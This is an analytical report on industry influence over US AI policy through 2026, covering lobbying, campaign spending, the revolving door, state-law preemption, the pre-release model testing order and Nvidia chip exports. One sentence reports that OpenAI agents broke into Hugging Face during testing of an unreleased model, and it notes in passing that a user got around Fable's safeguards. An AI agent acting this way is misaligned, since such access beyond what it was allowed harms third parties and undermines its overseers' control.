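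Judged by what companies give up to comply, Genesis is closer to an exchange that both sides wanted than to enlistment. No company appears to have joined under threat, and several had asked for such work. Genesis can still be described as enlistment in the sense that the state directs private technology toward its own strategy.

### Where officials' beliefs came from

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence in what senators said about AI. The study covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme to find which understandings of AI recurred. Industry witnesses "overwhelmingly" dominated, in Leach's view, though the paper's count of ten industry representatives among 16 participants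 does not match its total of 21.

Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". For example, DeepMedia's chief executive warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

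The examples do not support Leach's account that industry witnesses laid out this view and senators then took it up. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and the DeepMedia executive at the fifth. Senator Cory Booker compared AI to a genie that no one could put back in the bottle, two hearings before an Nvidia executive made the same comparison. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere, but the quoted testimony does not show that.

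The evidence is better on AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped future tools would help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Epistemic capture could work this way without anyone lying, although one remark by one senator is thin evidence that it did.

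Birhane and colleagues instead studied 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of capture, which fall under 27 mechanisms such as lobbying and hiring former officials. They sampled 75 of the articles from Reuters coverage around AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves and were chosen because they dealt with capture.

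In the sample, lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The Reuters articles from early 2025, when companies were writing their submissions, contained about three mechanisms each, up from about two in earlier periods. Companies may have been doing more, or Reuters may have been reporting more of what they did.

Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. With so little initial agreement, other readers might well have reached different totals. The researchers say the results don't measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation.

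One of the 27 mechanisms is "Government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat industry positions while playing down others. If an official and a company both warn about China, a reader could count this as capture even if the official had held the view for years. The study is useful for knowing what to look for, but it cannot show where a belief began.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot have created the government's fear of China, because security officials worried about Chinese AI before either company had much to do with Washington. The Pentagon warned about Chinese and Russian military investment in AI in its 2018 AI strategy, three years before Anthropic was founded. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Older technology companies could still have influenced officials, since Eric Schmidt,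 Google's former chief executive, was already leading a Pentagon advisory board in 2018.

Officials had their own reasons to regard China as a rival. OpenAI and Meta linked that rivalry to their own requests. Concluding from the rivalry that training on copyrighted books must be free requires a further argument, which AI companies had much to gain from making. If epistemic capture occurred, it probably involved that argument rather than the view of China as a rival.

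### Opposite requests, and the charge of protectionism

Companies have used China to argue for incompatible policies. OpenAI cited it in asking for fewer state rules. Anthropic cited it in asking for stricter export controls, while Nvidia argues that selling chips to China helps America stay ahead. Meta used it to defend open models, while Representative Michael McCaul used it to argue for restricting them. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August arguing that American leadership depends on an open AI ecosystem rather than on a single frontier model. The China argument alone therefore cannot explain why one of these policies wins.

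Some critics think the argument also helps keep out competitors. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media (2025) that OpenAI's references to Chinese models were a "competitive play", because DeepSeek and other open models threatened the company. DeepSeek gave away a model that OpenAI's customers could use instead of paying OpenAI. A ban on such models would have protected OpenAI's sales even if it did not improve security.

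Another of OpenAI's requests would have helped it against small American companies as well. It asked for faster security approval for AI tools sold to the government, and suggested limiting this to companies that met certain criteria, including being incorporated in the United States and having their own model in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark. Benchmark rank has little to do with whether a product keeps government data safe. The request resembles the barriers to entry that Stigler described, but it was one suggestion in a long list, and OpenAI also asked for help for start-ups.

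Critics make a similar charge against companies that emphasise safety. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. The charge has some merit. The controls on model weights that Anthropic requested would have had little effect on Anthropic itself, because it does not release its weights, but they could have hurt Meta. Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

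Other facts count against the charge. Anthropic told the White House that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic" should be required to test for them, a duty that would cover its own products. It answered Sacks that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. The charge is weakest as a claim about what Anthropic achieved, since the government sided with Meta on open models, reversed its controls on the H20 and later excluded Anthropic from defence work. Anthropic may have wanted rules that suited it, but it did not get them on most of these points.

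### Whether fewer rules make the country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri grants that AI raises real security problems and asks whether removing safety rules would help with them. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false promises.

The first is a lasting lead over rivals. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears within months, giving up safety rules to gain one is a poor trade. A defender of the race could reply that even a short lead matters if the leader can use it to build still better AI, which Abiri's figures do not rule out.

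The second promise is that fewer rules mean faster innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the cited research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A rule that requires cleaner cars may affect innovation differently from one that delays an AI model's release until it passes a test.

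Abiri's case is strongest against the third promise, greater security. In the near term, deregulation would remove safeguards against cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, it would make it easier for small groups to develop biological weapons, because nobody would check orders for synthetic DNA or test models for dangerous knowledge. In the long run, racing countries could deploy systems that none of them can control. An American safety rule could reduce the first two dangers even if China never adopted one, because attackers can also use American models.

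Abiri attributes the popularity of deregulation to companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. This describes a shared interest more than capture of one group by the other. Abiri's argument also does not fully address foreign models. Anyone can download R1, which answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, and an American rule on developers would not have changed those answers. Reducing that danger would require other safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, or an agreement that Chinese developers also follow.

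## Lobbying, campaign money and officials drawn from the industry

Companies take their arguments about China to decision-makers mostly through lobbyists, campaign money and people who move between industry and government. Campaign money matters most in Congress. Officials at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department do not run for office, so companies reach them through meetings, advisory posts and former colleagues. Courts and state legislatures settle much of copyright and consumer law, so a company can be powerful on those subjects but have little say over weapons or chips.

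### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before most of the campaign money arrived. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, and to people from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

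| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| The high status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

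Agenda-setting is the channel of influence closest to security policy. One of the experts' examples was the claim that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. On advocacy, one expert said members of Congress more or less have to meet lobbyists, since refusing looks like a snub.

The counts reflect what experts thought was important, which may differ from what changed policy. The researchers also found some of the experts through people they knew. The low ranking of donations is out of date. One expert mentioned a 2023 promise by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to fund candidates who shared its views on technology. By 2026, the firm's two founders had put $50 million into a single campaign network.

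Some of the experts saw no major problem yet with the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry, but another expected that it could reach the scale seen in the defence industry once AI rules existed.

### Lobbyists

Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and the subjects they lobby on. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI regulation, covers five years of these filings. It counts 1,332 people who lobbied on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the hiring.

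The US Chamber of Commerce employed 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than any other organisation. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Intuit 51 and Amazon 48. Much of this lobbying may not concern national security. Intuit sells tax and accounting software, and many of the clients were in health care, media or finance. The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once. Lobbyists must pick a broad heading for each activity, such as "Defense" or "Trade". A researcher could use these headings to isolate the security lobbying, which is not separated out in the headline figures.

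Data centres are closer to security policy because of their ties to the China argument. The number of lobbyists who mentioned them grew from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025. This is probably an undercount, since a lobbyist can write "energy infrastructure" instead. Some of the work also falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. For example, the consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the federal energy regulator, represents data centre companies in talks over the rules of the largest regional electricity market.

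Tanglis and O'Grady's figures cannot establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Lobbying rises when legislators propose more bills, including bills that companies fear, and a divided Congress fails to pass many bills that nobody lobbies against. The filings also list the subjects of lobbying but not what the lobbyists asked for.

AI developers spend fairly little on lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave eight times as much to one campaign network as either company reported.

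### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, one of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave the same amount. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave money to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

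Super PACs seeking more AI regulation outspent pro-industry ones. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses federal election filings to put total spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the pro-industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry. Another tracker's total is $79 million. The AI industry was divided, and some of its money paid for opposing campaigns in the same race.

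The table shows five of the races, with figures from Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
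| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and the attack on him looks like an attempt to warn other legislators. Leading the Future paid for the campaign against him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher used his victory speech to reject both companies and promise to regulate them. So even winning an election may not bring a company closer to the policy it wants. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047.

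After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, although Sataua also counts Moskowitz's seat as competitive. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews used the support for Graham against her by calling her "Data Center Darline".

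Win rates are a poor measure of this money's power. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes the win rate of about 92 percent achieved by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which AI groups modelled themselves, largely to races its candidates were favoured to win. They won all 74 of those races but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats can still be useful, since the winner may remember who helped.

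Losses are also hard to interpret. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Republicans backed by AI money would often have lost without it. Two groups hostile to the industry defeated all 11 of their general-election targets, but Gage cautions that most were Republicans running in a bad year for their party.

Advertising funded by AI super PACs makes it harder to claim that voters endorsed a candidate's AI policy. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement said a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

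The money may influence legislators mainly by making them fear the well-funded opponents that Stigler described. White thinks much of the crypto groups' power came from lawmakers' belief that the groups could not be beaten. That belief is harder to hold after November. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still kept more than $20 million for later elections.

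Very little of this is evidence about security policy in the narrow sense. Leading the Future's main demand concerns state laws. A member of Congress who feels indebted to it for its support might also vote for a larger military AI budget, but the election results cannot show that.

### People who move between government and industry

A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. It does not cover broad policy that affects many different groups. The official who appointed someone can also waive the ban in writing, after judging that person's financial interest too small to affect their work.

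David Sacks, a venture capitalist, needed such waivers when he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee, a status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep a private job, and he remained a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures. After he sold many holdings, the White House issued one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Sacks, who also had a part in stopping an order on testing AI models, left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined the council at about the same time.

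The waivers show that the White House knew about these interests and accepted them, but not that the interests determined Sacks's advice. Trump had promised lighter AI regulation before choosing an adviser who favoured it, so the appointment may reflect what the president already wanted. It still gave Sacks's industry contacts a way to reach the White House without a lobbyist.

Advisory bodies raise the same difficulty. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. It called for more Pentagon spending on AI, which would have benefited several of the members' employers. But members of Congress and Cabinet secretaries chose the commissioners, and could have chosen fewer from companies that sell to the government.

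In June 2025, the Army made four industry executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They were to advise on adopting new technology and stay out of projects that could benefit their companies. This rule covers specific contracts better than general advice, since an adviser who recommends buying more commercial AI helps the whole industry without being involved in any particular deal. The Army also gains influence over the companies, because the new officers take its priorities back to them.

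Former Army secretary Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI as a national security adviser in November 2026, two months after leaving the government. As secretary, he had pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of having it custom-built, a policy that helps companies like OpenAI. An information technology professor quoted in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) sees the appointment as part of a trend of hiring prominent officials to win government business. In 2024, OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board.

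The prospect of such jobs could lead serving officials to favor an industry, but Driscoll's support for commercial software may have been sincere. The hire does not necessarily give OpenAI access, since Driscoll reportedly left after clashing with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Federal law also temporarily restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old department, though they may advise an employer behind the scenes. OpenAI said Driscoll would help its teams understand what national security institutions need. In that role, a former official brings the state's priorities into the company. If OpenAI then builds its products around those needs, the government gains influence over it without issuing an order.

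### The fight over state AI laws

The dispute over preemption is mainly about domestic regulation, though supporters point to China to defend it. The dispute is a good test of influence because several large companies and the White House wanted preemption and many legislators did not.

The House passed a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking in November for another way to pass it. They considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final version left it out.

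Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on whether the administration wins in court and how much states fear losing money.

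Congress tried again in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats objected within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

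By September, members of both chambers faced more pressure to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026) expected slow progress in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. In early December 2026, Congress had still not overridden the state laws. Democrats had won control of Congress in November and were due to take over in January.

This record counts against the idea that AI companies control Congress. They had money, lobbyists and the president's support, yet the Senate voted almost unanimously against them. The terms on offer also got worse for them, from a ten-year ban in 2025 to a three-year ban with audits in 2026. They did better with the executive branch, where the president shared their aim and could act without a vote. The deadlock in Congress also helped them, because it passed no binding safety rules for frontier models either.

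## The 2026 executive order on testing models before release

While Congress was deadlocked, the White House set up a voluntary system for examining the strongest AI models before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview prompted the move. In April 2026 the company revealed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations. It also launched Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition, that month, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026).

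In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies then proposed better ways of getting such models to trusted security experts. Officials had learned of the danger from the company that made the model. This might suggest epistemic capture, although others can check whether a reported software flaw exists.

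Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had already announced agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI test their models before release. These were voluntary, like the promises to test models that the Biden White House obtained from leading developers in 2023. In early May, the Trump administration floated a mandatory federal review and then backed away from it, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. This retreat may have been the largest concession of the episode, and it is unclear who brought it about.

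### The cancelled signing

Industry officials began to receive details of a draft order on the evening of May 19. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days. On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

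Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser, reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that voluntary review could become mandatory, and that delays would help China. Semafor reported that the three men persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk reportedly denied pressing for a delay. OpenAI supported the order, according to one of Semafor's sources.

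Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. One of Axios's sources gave another explanation, saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a further explanation from Politico, which reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

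This is some of the best evidence of capture in the AI debate, because policy changed suddenly right after industry figures acted. However, the accounts of what the callers said come from unnamed sources. Trump had also promised lighter regulation long before May, so the callers may have mainly alerted him to a text he would have disliked anyway.

### The draft and the signed order

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. The table compares the leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full, with the final text, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

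| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to other "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release to other "trusted partners" |
| Agencies that set up the testing | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting others | The same, with the Commerce Secretary added to those consulted |
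| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities; the NSA's director decides | The same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | The section on testing does not authorise it | The same |

The main change was the length of access. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He added that Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", since Trump signed practically the same document.

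The cut from 90 days to 30 helps companies less than it appears to, because both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme. A developer could have offered a single day under either text. The shorter limit matters mainly if the government would have pressed companies for the full period. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer.

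A shorter review could also suit the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources to handle a long queue. They cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at a time if reviews took 90 days, and about two if they took 30.

Both versions give security agencies the leading role. Neither mentions CAISI, and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, appears only among those the lead agencies must consult. The threshold for covered models concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

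The clause on licensing was the same in both versions, so the callers did not win it. The clause is also narrow. It says that nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence, so the government keeps its other legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Coleman writes that the government reportedly acted after Amazon told officials how a user could get around Fable's safeguards.

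### The framework the public has not seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework. In June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It released them to the public on July 9.

The White House also pressed Meta to join the voluntary testing. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models. In late July, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework.

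On August 3 the White House said the framework was finished but declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. On August 4, officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people familiar with these discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

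- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days, as close to launch as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.
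- Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework.

The limit on employees is potentially the strictest of these terms. Companies often use new models internally before selling them, which earlier oversight proposals mostly didn't address. A developer that submits a model just before launch may already have used it for months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would come too late to prevent an incident like that.

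Excluding open-weight models leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose models anyone can download. A voluntary American programme could hardly have compelled them to take part, but it could have tested their published models without their permission. Nolan reports disagreement over how the exclusion affects American companies. Those that release open models avoid a possible delay but may lose customers who prefer a model the government has examined.

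Little information is available about how the government has used the framework. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said on August 27 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. In mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

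The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and it applies during training, so its written terms are broader than those of the June order. However, it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

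On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg, who reportedly helped stop the May order, both signed the accord. The accord may suit them better because it lets companies hire their own auditors, while the NSA's director decides which models the order covers.

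### Concessions on both sides

Supporters of the capture reading can point out that a few people close to the industry stopped an order the White House was about to sign, and that the final version cut the government's maximum access by two thirds. Before Trump signed it, Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that the draft was about as modest as a federal measure on frontier models could be. They thought its opponents objected to the government having any settled role at all.

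If that was the objection, the opponents lost, because an administration that took office promising to remove AI rules gained early access to the strongest models and a say in who else could use them first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the June order as part of a turn toward a more "custodial" policy. The change also followed an alarming event, which suggests that officials were acting on their own view of security. But the change was modest, which could reflect either strong company influence or mild alarm.

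The case for enlistment depends on how voluntary the testing is. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, find no penalties for staying out, but they warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. A short review close to launch is a small burden for a developer, so these incentives may be enough to persuade it to take part without any threat. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was probably a larger burden, because it delayed sales to most customers. OpenAI agreed to it in the same month that the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and may have feared similar treatment, though it may also have shared the government's concern about security.

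Mutual dependence fits the outcome better than either of the other readings. The government needed the companies to hand over their models, and the companies wanted to avoid a stricter system or a sudden ban. Each side gave something up. It is less clear that the companies bargained as a group.

### Why the split among companies matters

If OpenAI supported the order while Musk and Zuckerberg opposed it, the outcome in May was neither a win nor a loss for the industry as a whole. The companies may have disagreed because the order would have affected them differently. OpenAI was already submitting its models for testing, so the order would have required little more of it while bringing in its competitors. Meta was still outside the testing programme a month later and would have had to change more. Musk's reasons are harder to infer from the public reporting.

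The split also means that a stricter order would not have disproved capture. A company with large compliance teams and existing ties to federal testers might welcome a review that is harder for smaller rivals to pass. Semafor adds that OpenAI was then seeking state AI regulation with White House approval, despite Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. OpenAI apparently had its own influence and was using it to get more regulation.

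Smaller companies had little part in these discussions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. The three companies that reviewed the July draft had a chance to shape a system that would also apply to their competitors. Stigler worried about this kind of access, but officials also had a practical reason to consult the developers whose models they most wanted to test.

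### What secrecy hides

Someone leaked the draft order, so readers can compare it with the final version to judge how much the May calls changed it. Nobody has published the July and August versions of the framework, so readers can't make a similar comparison to see whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weakened it, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

The secrecy also hides disputes over individual models. If the NSA found a serious flaw and the developer released the model anyway, that would count against enlistment. It would be strong evidence for enlistment if the developer instead held the model back at a large cost to itself. Without a list of reviews and their results, outsiders cannot tell whether either has happened, or whether the government treats similar models from different companies alike.

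There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published benchmark could help developers train models to stay just below the threshold, and details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. These reasons do not obviously apply to the list of participating companies or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Critics who disagree about regulation want more openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger federal rules, argued that the framework cannot work if only technology companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, described it as "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing".

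Two proposals would allow more scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same authority sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres assess the standards independently, which they could do without making the benchmark public.

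## Nvidia and US controls on chip exports to China

AI companies disagreed with one another about the testing order, so it is hard to say whether the industry won. The sides are clearer on chip exports. Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China, while many members of Congress in both parties and much of the security establishment want to stop it.

Frontier models need huge numbers of chips, and China cannot make enough of its own. US regulators have restricted Nvidia's sales there since 2022 because they fear the chips would strengthen China's AI industry and military. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip weak enough to stay within the limits. It is better suited to running finished models (inference) than to training them. The H200, a full-strength chip that came out in 2023, calculates more than six times as fast as the H20, according to Nvidia's published specifications. It is a generation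 behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips.

| Date | Decision | In favour | Against | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule limits chip imports by most countries | Biden's security officials | Nvidia, Google | Security officials |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Members of both parties, Anthropic | Nvidia | Nvidia's opponents |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the diffusion rule | Nvidia, Google | Supporters of tighter controls | Nvidia |
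| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Nvidia, Sacks | Security experts, members of Congress | Nvidia |
| August 2025 | The government takes 15 percent of revenue from the sales | Trump | Some members of Congress | Trump, though Nvidia kept its access |
| Autumn 2025 | No Blackwell chips for China | Trump's senior advisers | Nvidia | The advisers |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25 percent share | Nvidia | Democrats and some Republicans | Nvidia, at a price |
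| November 2026 | Licences for chips sent to foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Members of both parties | Chinese firms and their suppliers | Nvidia's opponents |

### The diffusion rule and the H20

The Biden administration published the diffusion rule in its last week in office, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, but so had cloud companies and foreign governments. Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week to announce AI chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so he had diplomatic reasons to drop the limits. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of Nvidia's influence.

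On April 4, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Officials had spent months preparing limits on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and were ready to impose them within days, according to two sources in Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. After the dinner, the White House put the plan on hold. One source said this followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centres. Another person blamed some of the earlier delay on a lack of staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

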